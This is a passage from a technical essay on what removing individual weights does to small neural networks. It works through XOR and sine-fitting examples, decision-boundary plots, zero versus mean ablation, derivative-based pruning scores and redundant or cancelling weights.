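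Area switched measures how much the classifier changed, and the change isn't necessarily for the worse. XOR defines the correct class only at the corners of the square, so the classification of (0.5, 0.6) is neither right nor wrong, before or after the change.

The area switched also depends heavily on the window. On the unit square, removing h₁ → output switches the most area and removing any weight of h₂ switches the least, but in the larger window, removing any weight of h₂ switches the most. The strip between the two boundary lines fills three-quarters of the unit square but less than a third of the larger window, which has far more room above the strip. Since XOR inputs are 0 or 1, the unit square is the natural choice here. For other tasks, the range of inputs the network will receive is a reasonable guide. Any figure for area switched needs its window stated.

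The area switched also doesn't show whether the boundary turned or shifted. In *On the Decision Boundaries of Neural Networks*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) track the directions of the boundary with a polygon computed from the weights of a network with one hidden layer. Each straight piece of the boundary is perpendicular to one of the polygon's sides. They pruned a network with two inputs and 40 hidden units, then retrained it from various starting values. The polygon kept its orientation best when the remaining weights restarted from their original values, as in a lottery ticket. In another example, deleting a hidden unit changes neither the polygon nor the boundary. But some sides can correspond to lines that are not part of the boundary, and a shift caused by a bias does not turn the polygon.

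### Turning a weight down gradually

Instead of removing a weight at once, one can multiply it by a factor t and lower t from 1 to 0. This shows when each input switches class. With the output weight of h₂ scaled in this way, the XOR network's score is

f = h₁ − 2t·h₂ − 0.5

The lower edge of the strip stays at x₁ + x₂ = 0.5. While t is above 0.5, the upper edge lies at

x₁ + x₂ = (2t − 0.5) / (2t − 1)

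This gives 1.5 for the intact network, 1.625 at t = 0.9 and 2 at t = 0.75. The edge reaches the corner (1, 1) when the weight has lost only a quarter of its size. No other point in the unit square changes class after that, although the score at the corner keeps rising from 0 to 1.5. Outside the square, the edge keeps moving away, reaching 3.5 at t = 0.6, and there is no upper edge when t is 0.5 or less.

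Scaling the output weight of h₁, by contrast, moves both edges of the strip toward the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, where they meet at t = 0.5 and the strip vanishes. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both switch at that value of t.

The three weights of h₂ tolerate the least shrinkage. Each causes an error when t falls to 0.75, while the three weights of h₁ last until t = 0.5. This reverses the ranking by how much of the unit square changes class when each weight is removed. A weight can therefore have a small effect when removed, yet cause an error after only a little shrinkage.

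For an output weight, the score at each input changes linearly with t. If an input scores F in the intact network and G after the ablation, and F and G have opposite signs, the input switches class at t = G / (G − F). At (1, 1), that is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. For an input weight, the slope can change when the hidden unit turns on or off. In a network with one hidden layer, the score still only rises or only falls as t decreases, so no input switches twice.

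With a second hidden layer, an input can switch classes and then switch back as a weight shrinks to zero. In the ten-weight network with two parallel strips, we multiply the weight from x₁ to h₁ by t and lower t from 1 to 0. The score at (1, 0) starts at −0.25, rises to +0.25 at t = 0.5 and returns to −0.25 at t = 0. The point is in the positive class while t is between 0.75 and 0.25. The intact and ablated networks give (1, 0) the same score, so comparing only those two would suggest that the weight has no effect there.

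### Colours, margins and empty areas

A map of the predicted classes shows only the sign of the score. Removing x₁ → h₁ lowers the score at (1, 1) from −0.5 to −1.5, but the class map looks the same there before and after. A score map shows the change if its colour scale can distinguish small differences near the data points. If the plot runs from 0 to 5 on both axes, the XOR network's score at the far corner is −8.5, and a colour scale wide enough to include that score leaves the data points, with margins of 0.5, barely tinted.

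Plotting probabilities can hide large changes in the score. Classifiers often convert the score to a probability with the sigmoid function, which turns a score of 10 into 0.99995 and a score of 5 into 0.993. An ablation that halved the score from 10 to 5 would hardly alter the colour. Many plotting programs also rescale the colours separately for each panel, so a tiny change in one panel looks as dark as a huge change in another. A single scale for all panels, with a neutral colour at zero, avoids this.

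Large parts of a window may contain no data. The network's predictions there depend on how it extends the pattern from elsewhere, and an ablation can change them completely without affecting any example. It helps to plot the data points on every panel and to report how many of them changed class alongside the area that changed.

Hobson's (2022) blog series *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show* includes pictures of this kind for larger removals. One post, *Train first VS prune first in neural networks*, uses a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on spiral data. The plots colour each point by the network's output and include the training data. Before pruning, the network classified almost all the points correctly and with confidence.

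Hobson then deleted half the nodes in both hidden layers at random and added each deleted node's average contribution to the next layer's biases (a mean ablation). This often put large parts of the plane in the wrong class. In a second test, Hobson deleted the nodes whose outputs varied least across the training data, and the new picture looked identical to the original.

The compensation helps explain the second result, since adjusted biases can fully replace a node whose output is constant. A commenter on the post proposes that deleting a node whose output has standard deviation X raises the loss, the measure of error that training minimises, by at most K times X, where K depends on the sizes of the network's weights. If those weights are large, deleting a node can matter even when its output varies only slightly.

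The post's title refers to the order of removing nodes and training. Networks with random nodes removed worked well only when the removal came before training. When the least variable nodes were removed instead, both orders gave similar pictures, and the remaining weights of the two networks were clearly correlated. Hobson took this as a sign that some nodes do nothing useful and that the rest often take on similar roles without them.

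These results don't isolate the effect of a single weight, because random deletion left 25 nodes in each layer and therefore only 625 of the 2,500 connections between the layers. "Visually indistinguishable" also refers to a side-by-side comparison of two plots, and a map of their difference might have revealed small changes.

### Slices through more than two inputs

With three inputs the boundary is a surface, but an image classifier has thousands of inputs, and no one can draw its whole boundary. One option is to project everything onto two dimensions. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) lists three drawbacks of doing this: different inputs can land on the same point, distances become distorted, and a point can't be traced back to a unique input. A slice avoids all three by showing only the inputs that lie on one plane.

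Somepalli and colleagues choose three images from the dataset and draw the plane that passes through them, so every point on it is a blend of the three. They use real images because planes far from the data are nearly featureless. When they scrambled the images' pixels first, the plots showed large, smooth regions. They also proved that a network whose output varies smoothly enough is nearly constant over most of a high-dimensional input space. Most ablations would therefore probably seem to do nothing on a plane chosen at random.

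Somepalli and colleagues extended their window only slightly beyond the three images. *Model X-ray* (2024), which looks for hidden backdoors in image classifiers, uses the same kind of plane but raises the setting that controls its extent from 1 to 5. The wider window shows more of the boundary, but it also includes more inputs that don't resemble any real image.

Even a plane through the data can miss a change completely. If a corner pixel is zero in all three images that define the plane, it is zero everywhere on the plane, so removing any first-layer weight from that pixel produces a blank panel. The removal might still change the predicted class of another image where that pixel is bright. Somepalli and colleagues averaged their agreement score over 500 planes, which makes missing a change less likely but does not rule it out.

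Paiton and colleagues place their slices where the boundary is close. Starting from a test image, they search for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. Any two of these directions define a plane that can be drawn. For 100 images, they also measured the distance to the boundary along 100 random directions within the larger space that the chosen directions span. This distance grew slowly and mostly smoothly as they added dimensions, though in some slices the boundary was much farther away between two of the chosen directions than along either. In the ordinarily trained network, many random directions left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary, and they excluded those directions from the results.

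Paiton and colleagues compared training methods rather than ablations, but it would be useful to measure the distance from an example to the boundary before and after removing a weight. Unlike a margin, this distance can also be compared between networks with the same inputs.

### Exact pieces

For ReLU networks, a slice does not have to rely on a grid. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, compute every fold line and the decision boundary on a two-dimensional slice:

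1. Choose a polygon on the slice as the window.
2. Cut it along the fold lines of the first layer, which are straight.
3. Within each piece the first layer is linear, so the fold lines of the second layer are also straight there. Cut each piece along them.
4. Repeat for the remaining layers.
5. In each final piece, draw the line where the score is zero, if it passes through.

For a network with 1,000 hidden units in one layer and about 8,000 inputs, this took 134 seconds and found 132,000 pieces. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 pieces took about seven minutes. An ablation study needs a new run for every weight, which is practical with 20 weights.

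Most of the lines in the resulting pictures are fold lines, where the class does not change, so the pictures need careful reading. The boundary can also move out of view. Humayun and colleagues followed a classifier of two cat breeds during training, and between epochs 100 and 150 the boundary moved entirely outside the window of one of their slices, though the network still had a boundary elsewhere. An ablation could move the boundary out of view in the same way.

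SplineCam works only in two dimensions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) left slices of more than two dimensions to future research, and researchers were still using the two-dimensional version in November 2026, when *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) appeared. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) states that SplineCam also cannot handle max-pooling, which many image classifiers use to keep the largest of several neighbouring values. Humayun and colleagues include max-pooling in their theory but replaced it with averaging in their VGG experiments, so the exact boundary in those pictures is that of a modified network.

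Other programs list the linear regions of the whole input space, rather than only those in a slice. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) surveys several, including some that start in one region and work outward through its neighbours. Gaines and Bi's program does this by checking which hidden units can turn on or off at each region's edges. Each such change leads to a new region.

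The number of regions to list rises steeply with network size. In their experiments with five inputs, a network with one hidden layer of four units had 16 regions, while networks with four layers of 16 units averaged about 5 million. For a housing-price network with eight inputs and 128 hidden units, they stopped the search at 8 million. Very sparse networks are at the low end of this range, so it may be possible to list every region even when there are too many inputs to draw them. Someone would still have to decide which parts of the list to look at.

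### Lists of examples and pictures of weights

A method that takes less computation, and works for any number of inputs, is to run the intact and ablated networks on the same test examples and list those that switch class, with their scores from both networks. Looking through the listed images might show, for instance, that most are handwritten sevens with a crossbar. The list also includes new errors and corrections that cancel out in the accuracy figure. But it covers only the test set, so it will be empty if the boundary moves only through a gap between examples. Sorting all the examples by how much their margin shrank can help identify those that nearly switched.

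In an image classifier, one can also draw the weights themselves. If a first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, its weights form a picture of the same shape as the input, and removing one weight blanks one pixel of that picture. The picture shows where on the image the removed connection was and whether the neighbouring weights have similar values. It does not show how much the unit's output affects the score, or whether the removal changes any example's predicted class.

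Weights in deeper layers are harder to draw because they connect units to other units, so a reader first needs to know what those units detect. *Visualizing Weights* describes a workaround called expanded weights, which multiplies the weights of successive layers and ignores or simplifies the non-linear steps between them. In one image classifier, this made certain units appear unaffected by inputs that excited them in some contexts and inhibited them in others, because the two effects cancelled in the multiplication.

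The XOR network has the same problem. Each input reaches the output through h₁ with a weight product of 1 and through h₂ with one of −2, so both expanded weights are −1. With these weights, the score would fall whenever either input rises, but the actual score rises with the inputs until they add up to 1.

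## What it means for a weight to be necessary

A weight is necessary if the network fails without it, and someone has to decide what counts as failing. Let E be any measure of error, with lower values being better. For that measure and a tolerance ε, a weight is necessary if

E(network without the weight) − E(intact network) > ε

For this test, the experimenter chooses the measure E, the tolerance ε, the value that replaces the connection's signal, and whether the other weights may change afterwards. Two experimenters who choose differently can disagree about the same weight without either being wrong.

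### The criterion and the tolerance

In the six-weight XOR network, every weight is necessary if E counts the errors on the four data points and ε is zero. If one error is acceptable, only the output weight of h₁ is necessary. Other measures rank the weights differently. The table adds the area switched and two common training losses, squared error and cross-entropy, each loss being averaged over the four points. Squared error is the squared difference between the score and a target of 0.5 or −0.5. Cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score at a positive point and the negative of the score at a negative point, so it is large when the score is far on the wrong side.

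| Weight removed | Errors | Unit square switched | Rise in squared error | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ or x₂ → h₁ | 1 | 56.25% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Any weight of h₂ | 1 | 12.5% | 1.0 | 0.31 |
| h₁ → output | 2 | 75% | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The weights of h₂ rank last by area but first by cross-entropy. Removing any of them affects only a corner of the square, but it leaves the score at (1, 1) at 1.5, far on the wrong side. Removing h₁ → output puts two points on the wrong side by only 0.5 and moves (1, 1) further onto the right side, which partly offsets the increase in cross-entropy. With squared error, half of the increase from removing x₁ → h₁ comes from (1, 1), even though that point only moves further onto the correct side.

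Le Cun and colleagues found a similar disagreement between squared error and classification errors in a digit classifier with about 10,000 parameters. Their estimates of each parameter's importance suggested that several large groups were expendable, so they removed the entire second-to-last layer, halving the number of parameters. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on new digits, yet the network misclassified fewer new digits than before. Whether the layer was necessary therefore depends on which error is measured.

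*Characterizing and improving the fault tolerance of artificial neural networks* (Segee, 1992) compares two further measures for networks that have to follow a curve. The maximum deviation is the largest error at any single input. It suits a classifier, whose output only has to stay on the right side of a threshold, but on a curve it gives the same score to one large error as to equally large errors everywhere. The root mean square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error, measures the overall fit.

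A tolerance of zero works for counting errors but not for an average loss, because removing almost any working weight changes the loss at least slightly. Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, points out that a parameter's saliency, the rise in loss when the parameter is set to zero, can be negative, meaning that the loss falls.

One way to set the tolerance is to compare the removal with a random one. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for circuits in language models, which are sets of parts that supposedly carry out one task. They zeroed each circuit, then zeroed the same number and type of other parts, chosen at random, and counted only the extra loss of accuracy from removing the circuit as evidence of necessity. Most circuits passed this test. But when the parts were large, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy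 hardly more than removing the circuits of other tasks. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. A part can therefore be necessary for a task because the model needs it for tasks in general. In a network with 20 weights, the comparison is easy because each removal can be compared with the 19 others.

### Zero or the average

Zeroing the weight from x₁ to h₂ means that the connection delivers 0 to h₂ whatever x₁ is. In mean ablation, it delivers its average value instead. Over the four XOR points, x₁ averages 0.5, and the weight is 1, so the average signal is 0.5. To put it in place, set the weight to zero and add 0.5 to the bias of h₂:

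h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.5)

Zeroing the weight had this same effect when the inputs were coded as −1 and +1. The network computes "x₁" and makes two errors, whereas with zero it computed OR and made one. The next table gives the results of mean ablation for each kind of weight, with the scores at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) in that order. (The two inputs are interchangeable, so x₂ → h₁ and x₂ → h₂ behave like their counterparts.)

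| Weight removed | Scores with the mean | Errors, zero | Errors, mean | Squared error, zero | Squared error, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ | 0, 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 0, with 2 ties | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| x₁ → h₂ | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| h₂ → output | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1, with 2 ties | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| h₁ → output | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A point exactly on the boundary is a tie and has no class. Removing h₁ → output causes the most wrong answers when the removed connection is replaced with zero, but it causes fewer than removing x₁ → h₂ when the mean is used instead. For x₁ → h₂, switching from zero to the mean halves the squared error but doubles the number of wrong answers.

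The squared errors fall for a general reason, which Coello de Portugal Mecke, Alyoussef and colleagues (2025), in *STADE*, derive for a single weight. Suppose that a connection with weight w carries an input with mean μ and variance σ². If one removes the connection and adds a constant c to the unit's bias, the unit's weighted sum changes by c minus the missing signal. The average square of that change is

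c² − 2cμw + (σ² + μ²)w²

This is smallest when c = μw, the average signal, and then equals σ²w². Zeroing the weight, which sets c = 0, gives (σ² + μ²)w². For h₂ → output, w is −2, and h₂ has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The two formulas therefore give 0.75 and 1.0, as in the table.

Zero ablation and mean ablation differ most when the weight's input is large but hardly varies. If the input is constant, its variance σ² is zero and mean ablation changes nothing, while zeroing the weight can ruin the network's performance. Whether such a weight is necessary depends on whether the question is about the connection or the information it carries.

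The difference also affects which weights a pruning program deletes. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues compared two scores on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The first score multiplies the size of a weight by the overall size of its input, and the second multiplies it by how much the input varies. They used each score to delete 80 per cent of the weights in one type of layer whose inputs do not average zero. The second score left the model slightly better at predicting text, with a perplexity of 10.06 against 10.41 (lower is better).

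The mean is the best constant for preserving a unit's weighted sum, but not necessarily for preserving the network's decisions. If x₁ → h₂ delivers a constant a instead of x₁, the point (0, 1) is wrong when a is above 0.25, and (1, 1) is wrong when a is below 0.75. Any value between 0.25 and 0.75 therefore causes two errors, including the mean, 0.5. The connection carries only 0 or 1 on the data, and fixing it at either value causes one error. Resample ablation, which replaces the signal with its value on another, randomly chosen input, also causes one error on average.

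The case for setting a weight to zero is that this is the same as removing the connection, needs no data, and gives a result that applies directly to a pruned network. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damages language models by zeroing weights, on the grounds that zero is the most transparent fixed rule. As a check, the study also set the damaged weights to the average weight in their matrix and got nearly the same results. That average is close to zero, however, and mean ablation uses the average of a signal rather than of weights, so the check has little bearing on it.

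The usual objection to replacing a signal with zero is that zero can be an unusual value for that signal. According to *Circuit Breaking* (2023), a zero from a unit that rarely outputs zero can itself strongly affect the next unit, and using the mean comes closer to withholding information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation deletes only the information that varies across the data and keeps whatever is constant. Mean ablation of x₁ → h₂ also gives the same result under either coding of the XOR inputs, while the result of zeroing depends on the coding.

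But the mean depends on the data. If 80 per cent of the examples had x₁ = 1, the mean signal would be 0.8, and the network would get (1, 1) right and only (0, 1) wrong.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement value can do harm. "Deletion" removes information about the input. "Spoofing" adds false information, as when the replacement makes the network treat one input like another or produces a combination of signals that never came up in training. To minimise spoofing, they use the constant that gives the lowest loss. In a small language model given the task of completing sentences with the right name, this "optimal ablation" of a typical part caused 11 per cent of the damage that zero did and 33 per cent of the damage that the mean did. The parts were whole blocks of the model, so the figures may not carry over to single weights,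 but they suggest that zeroing a part can make it look much more important than it is, because much of the damage can come from the choice of zero as the replacement.

Replacing values with zeros can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes the reverse test, which keeps only a proposed circuit and replaces everything else. The model's prediction survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeros and in 3 per cent with resampled values. It survived more often with zeros partly because they also removed the parts of the model that counteracted the prediction.

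Both versions run in seconds on a very small network, so there is little reason to choose between them. When their results differ for a weight, the signal's average is usually the reason. For XOR, the choice changes how much damage each removal does, but not whether the weight is necessary for classifying all four points correctly. The proof that XOR needs six weights holds for any bias values, so no constant can make up for a missing weight.

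### Estimating the damage from derivatives

Pruning methods often estimate the effect of removing a weight without removing it. Write g_k for the derivative of the loss with respect to weight w_k, and H_kk for the second derivative. Setting the weight to zero changes it by −w_k, so the first two terms of a Taylor series give

change in loss ≈ −g_k·w_k + ½·H_kk·w_k²

The first term uses the slope of the loss at the weight's trained value, and the second corrects for the loss's curvature. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) point out in *SNIP* that testing m weights by removal takes m + 1 passes over the data, whereas one forward and one backward pass give the first derivatives for all the weights at once. Their method uses only the size of the first term and prunes the network before training, when the slopes are still steep.

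Le Cun and colleagues used only the second term in Optimal Brain Damage, reasoning that training ends at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. They also ignored all terms beyond the second, and the mixed second derivatives, which describe how one weight's effect depends on another. The mixed derivatives multiply changes in two different weights, so ignoring them doesn't affect the estimate when only one weight is removed. For a single-weight ablation, the estimate therefore depends on the slope being zero and the higher terms being negligible.

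The XOR network satisfies both conditions if the loss is squared error. Its error is exactly zero, so the slope of the loss is also zero, and the second term gives the exact rise in loss for each of the six weights. With cross-entropy, the slope is not zero, because the loss would keep falling if the scores grew larger.

| Weight removed | True rise in cross-entropy | Estimate from both terms | Estimate from the second term |
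|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ or x₂ → h₁ | 0.057 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Any weight of h₂ | 0.307 | 0.306 | 0.118 |
| h₁ → output | 0.151 | 0.176 | 0.176 |

One data point lies exactly where h₂ switches on, so the estimates for h₂'s input weights use the slope in the direction of the removal. Both terms together come close to the actual damage. Using the second term alone would rank h₁ → output as the most important weight, but removing any weight of h₂ does twice as much damage as removing that one.

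Even with both terms, the estimate can be badly wrong, because derivatives describe the loss near the trained value and zero may be far from it. Evci notes that the neglected part grows with the cube of the step. Suppose a correctly classified point has a score of 10, and one connection contributes 15 to that score. Without that connection, the score is −5 and the cross-entropy rises by about 5. But at a score of 10 the network is so confident that the loss is almost flat, so the two terms predict a rise of only 0.006 and the weight looks expendable. Gorodkin, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Universal Distribution of Saliencies for Pruning in Layered Neural Networks*, trained their networks towards targets of ±0.9 instead of ±1 to reduce this kind of error. In a ReLU network, the estimate can also miss a unit that switches on or off as the weight moves to zero.

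Le Cun and colleagues compared their predictions with the actual loss as they deleted more of a network's 2,578 parameters. The two agreed well for about the first 800 deletions. After that, the mixed derivatives began to matter, and so did the higher-order terms, because the remaining parameters were larger. The test measured the combined effect of many deletions, so it does not show how accurate the estimate was for each parameter.

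One clear advantage of the second-derivative score over ranking weights by size is that rescaling a ReLU unit does not change it. If rescaling multiplies the input weights by ten, the second derivatives with respect to them shrink a hundredfold, so H_kk·w_k² stays the same. Gorodkin and colleagues found that in networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, if the inputs and weights are random enough, an input weight's score is proportional to the square of that weight times the square of the unit's output weight. This is close to the product that worked best when Frankle and Carbin pruned XOR networks.

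### When the other weights may adjust

An ablation leaves the other weights alone. One can also ask whether the network could manage without the weight if the others changed, and this is the test that Hassibi and Stork built into their pruning method, Optimal Brain Surgeon. They look for the set of changes that brings weight k to zero with the smallest rise in loss, using all the second derivatives. The answer is a formula for how every other weight should move, and a score for the rise that remains:

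w_k² / (2·[H⁻¹]_kk)

Here H is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. At a minimum of the loss, this score is never higher than the Optimal Brain Damage score, because leaving the other weights unchanged is one of the options.

Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon can give the same weight very different scores. Suppose two weights both equal 1, each has a second derivative of 1, and their mixed derivative is 0.9, as might happen if their inputs were nearly the same. Optimal Brain Damage scores each weight at 0.5. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores each at 0.095, because raising the other weight from 1 to 1.9 offsets most of the effect of the removal. With a tolerance of 0.2, each weight is necessary if the other stays fixed but not if the other can adjust.

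Hassibi and Stork tested three pruning methods by having each delete one parameter from an XOR network with sigmoid units, six weights and three biases. Magnitude pruning deleted the output unit's bias, Optimal Brain Damage deleted an input weight, and Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a hidden unit's bias. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve XOR without retraining. They report that retraining could not bring the error of the other two networks back to zero.

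For the input weight, the failure was unavoidable, since XOR needs all six weights. For the output bias it was not. With σ as the sigmoid function, the score

σ(10x₁ + 10x₂ − 5) − 1.2·σ(x₁ + x₂)

has the right sign at all four points and uses no output bias. Retraining from where Hassibi and Stork's network stood did not find a solution like this one. "Necessary even after retraining" can therefore mean that no values of the remaining weights would work, which takes a proof, or that one training procedure failed to find any, which is what experiments usually show.

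### Zeroing every weight in a sine network

In 1991, Segee and Carter ran one of the earliest full sets of single-weight ablations. Their networks had one input and one output and learned the sine function between −π and π from 50 evenly spaced points. They trained pairs of networks from identical starting weights for 30,000 passes through the data. They trained one network in each pair normally and pruned the other during training, removing the hidden unit with the lowest estimated relevance after every 500 passes. They then zeroed each weight in turn, without retraining, and recorded the rise in RMS error.

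In the pair they show as typical, the normal network had 180 weights and the pruned one had 62. Both contained several weights whose removal, one at a time, raised the error by at least 0.707. That is the RMS value of the sine function itself, so a network that had lost one of these weights did worse than one that always outputs zero. (The paper's conclusion calls such networks "inherently fault tolerant", but the word "not" is evidently missing, since the next sentence says that losing one weight often ruins the result.)

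The normal network had almost three times as many weights as the pruned network, but this did not protect it when a weight was zeroed. The pruned network's weights were slightly larger and its errors rose slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The largest rises in error generally came from zeroing weights attached to the most relevant units. Even those units had weights that made almost no difference when zeroed, so a unit's relevance is a poor guide to whether each of its weights is necessary.

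Segee found the same in a longer study, in which pruning reduced a network from 100 hidden units to 30. In networks of 100 units trained on a wider stretch of the sine curve, removing the single most important weight raised the RMS error by between 1.4 and 2.8, depending on the training method. Networks whose units respond only to inputs near a certain value learned the same curve, but their error rose far less when they lost a weight. The fragility came from how the first kind of network had learned the sine function, not from the function itself.

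Segee also warns against averaging the damage over all the weights. Adding weights that do nothing lowers the average without making the network sturdier. The share of weights that are necessary has the same weakness. If 20 weights are necessary in both the network of 180 and the network of 62, the share is 11 per cent in one and 32 per cent in the other. The damage from the worst single removal is a safer basis for comparison, because adding idle weights cannot lower it.

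### Large weights in networks that start sparse

More recently, Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) studied networks that were sparse throughout training. In *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology*, they trained image classifiers that had three hidden layers of 1,000 units, with only 1 per cent of the possible connections into each layer. After every pass through the data, they deleted the weakest connections and added the same number of new ones elsewhere. After training, they removed connections in three different orders without retraining.

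Removing the largest weights first made accuracy fall very steeply, often to its lowest level before a tenth of the connections had been removed. With random removal, accuracy declined gradually and reached that level when around 80 per cent of the connections had been removed. Removing the smallest weights first lowered accuracy only a little, even at 80 per cent. The pattern held on four image datasets, three of handwritten characters and one of clothing.

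The weights were removed cumulatively, and the sparse layers had about 28,000 connections, so the first 1 per cent removed included about 280 of the largest weights. The results therefore show that the network needed its large weights as a group, but not whether it needed any one of them. They also show that a network with 99 per cent of its connections missing can still contain many that it hardly needs.

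### Survivors of pruning

Finding that every remaining weight in a pruned network is necessary does not by itself show that pruning has exposed the essential mechanism, because the result comes partly from the selection. Pruning deletes the weights that score as unimportant, so the remaining ones will look important on any test that resembles the score. In Segee and Carter's pruned network, no weight smaller than about 0.3 was left, and zeroing small weights had done little damage.

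Pruning with Optimal Brain Surgeon almost guarantees that each remaining weight will appear necessary when it is ablated. Hassibi and Stork used the method to cut a network for a small logic task from 39 weights to 4 with no loss of accuracy. It stops when removing any remaining weight would greatly increase the error, even after the other weights are adjusted. Zeroing one of those weights without adjusting the others increases the error at least as much, to the extent that the method's second-derivative estimate is accurate. Ablating weights in the finished network therefore mostly confirms that the stopping rule was applied.

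Pruning can also make a weight necessary that was not necessary before. In the example of the two weights with nearly identical inputs, removing one from the intact network raises the loss by 0.5. If a pruning program deletes the first and the second grows to 1.9, removing the second raises the loss by another 1.8. The second weight is then necessary to the pruned network but not to the task, because the first would have become the critical one if the program had deleted the second instead.

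A fairer test is to zero the same weights in the network before pruning. Segee and Carter could make this comparison because their two networks started out identical. Almost every weight in the pruned network had a counterpart in the normal one, of similar size and with a similar effect when zeroed. In that case, pruning had mostly removed idle weights, and the critical weights had already been critical before pruning. Segee and Carter tested only one simple function and one pruning method, and they reported plots described as typical, without statistics, so other networks need their own comparison.

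Selection can leave unnecessary weights in a network. Sulyok and colleagues deleted the weakest connections after every pass, yet most of the final connections could still be removed, smallest first, with little loss of accuracy. Some of these were recent additions that had not had time to grow. Others may have been large enough to survive each round of deletion despite being redundant.

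## Redundancy and cancellation between weights

Removing a weight can be harmless because another part of the network does the same job. It can also break a network that would work if a second weight were removed too. In both cases, testing one weight at a time is misleading about what the network needs. Adding a few units to the XOR network is enough to produce either case. The network's score depends only on the sum of its inputs, s = x₁ + x₂.

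### A spare copy

Give the network two copies of h₁, each a separate unit with its own three weights, and double the output weight of h₂ to match:

f = ReLU(s) + ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 0.5

The positive region is the strip where s lies between 0.25 and 1.75, and the network classifies all four data points correctly. Removing either copy's output weight leaves

ReLU(s) − 4·ReLU(s − 1) − 0.5

which also gets all four right. But the strip now runs only from 0.5 to about 1.17, and 41 per cent of the unit square has changed class. Removing both output weights makes every prediction negative.

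Accuracy does not reflect this because it depends only on the sign of the score. At (1, 0), the score is 1.5 in the intact network, 0.5 without one copy and −0.5 without either. Each removal lowers the score by 1, but only the second changes its sign.

Of the network's nine weights, only the three that belong to h₂ are necessary when tested one at a time. The other six cannot all be removed together, because XOR needs at least six weights. Of the 15 pairs these six form, seven break XOR when removed. For example, cutting x₁ off from both copies puts (1, 0) in the negative class. Cutting x₁ off from one copy and x₂ off from the other does no harm, because each input still reaches one copy.

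### A backup that leaves no trace

The boundary gave the spare copy away, but it doesn't always. This network has one input, x, and two hidden layers:

a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x)

c = ReLU(a − b), d = ReLU(b)

f = c + d − 0.5

The sum c + d equals the larger of a and b. Since a and b are equal, zeroing x → a or x → b alone leaves the score unchanged at every input and the boundary at x = 0.5, so the removal can't be detected from any plot or test set. Zeroing both makes the score −0.5 at every input, which leaves no boundary.

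Gradually reducing either weight also has no effect, but multiplying x → a or x → b by 1.1 moves the boundary to about 0.45. An experimenter who only shrinks weights would not discover that these two matter.

The two removals are harmless for different reasons. In the intact network c outputs zero, so cutting x → a removes a connection that was not contributing to the output. Cutting x → b switches off d, which alone was driving the output, but it also stops b from suppressing c, so c drives the output instead.

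Each connection can fully replace the other only if their weights are equal, which would rarely happen in training. If x → a had a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, cutting x → b would move the boundary from 0.5 to about 0.56. Cutting x → a would still leave the boundary at 0.5, so the test would reveal the active route but not the backup.

### Weights that cancel

Segee noted in 1992 that two units can contribute large, opposite values that sum to zero, so losing either one changes the output a great deal. Adding two more copies of ReLU(s) to the original six-weight XOR network, one with an output weight of +3 and one with −3, creates such a pair.

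| Output weights removed | Scores at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 100% |
| +3 | −0.5, −2.5, −2.5, −6.5 | 50% |
| −3 | −0.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5 | 75% |
| Both | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 100% |

Removing both added units restores the original function for all inputs, not only those in the data. Yet each of the 12 weights in this network is necessary when tested individually, including the six in the added units. In the network with the spare copy, three of the nine weights are necessary by the same test. The number of individually necessary weights can therefore be higher or lower than the six that XOR requires.

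Something close to the +3 and −3 has appeared in a network that nobody designed by hand. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. Fakhar and Hilgetag then cut its neurons and connections, first singly and then in combinations, without retraining it.

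Removing the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection. But silencing neuron 0, which cuts that loop and ten other connections, did no harm.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One of the network's inputs drives it strongly, and the loop inhibits it. Without the loop, neuron 0 wins the competition between outputs too often and the player sits still. Also cutting the input's connection to neuron 0 removes the drive, and the score recovers. Cutting only that connection makes no notable difference.

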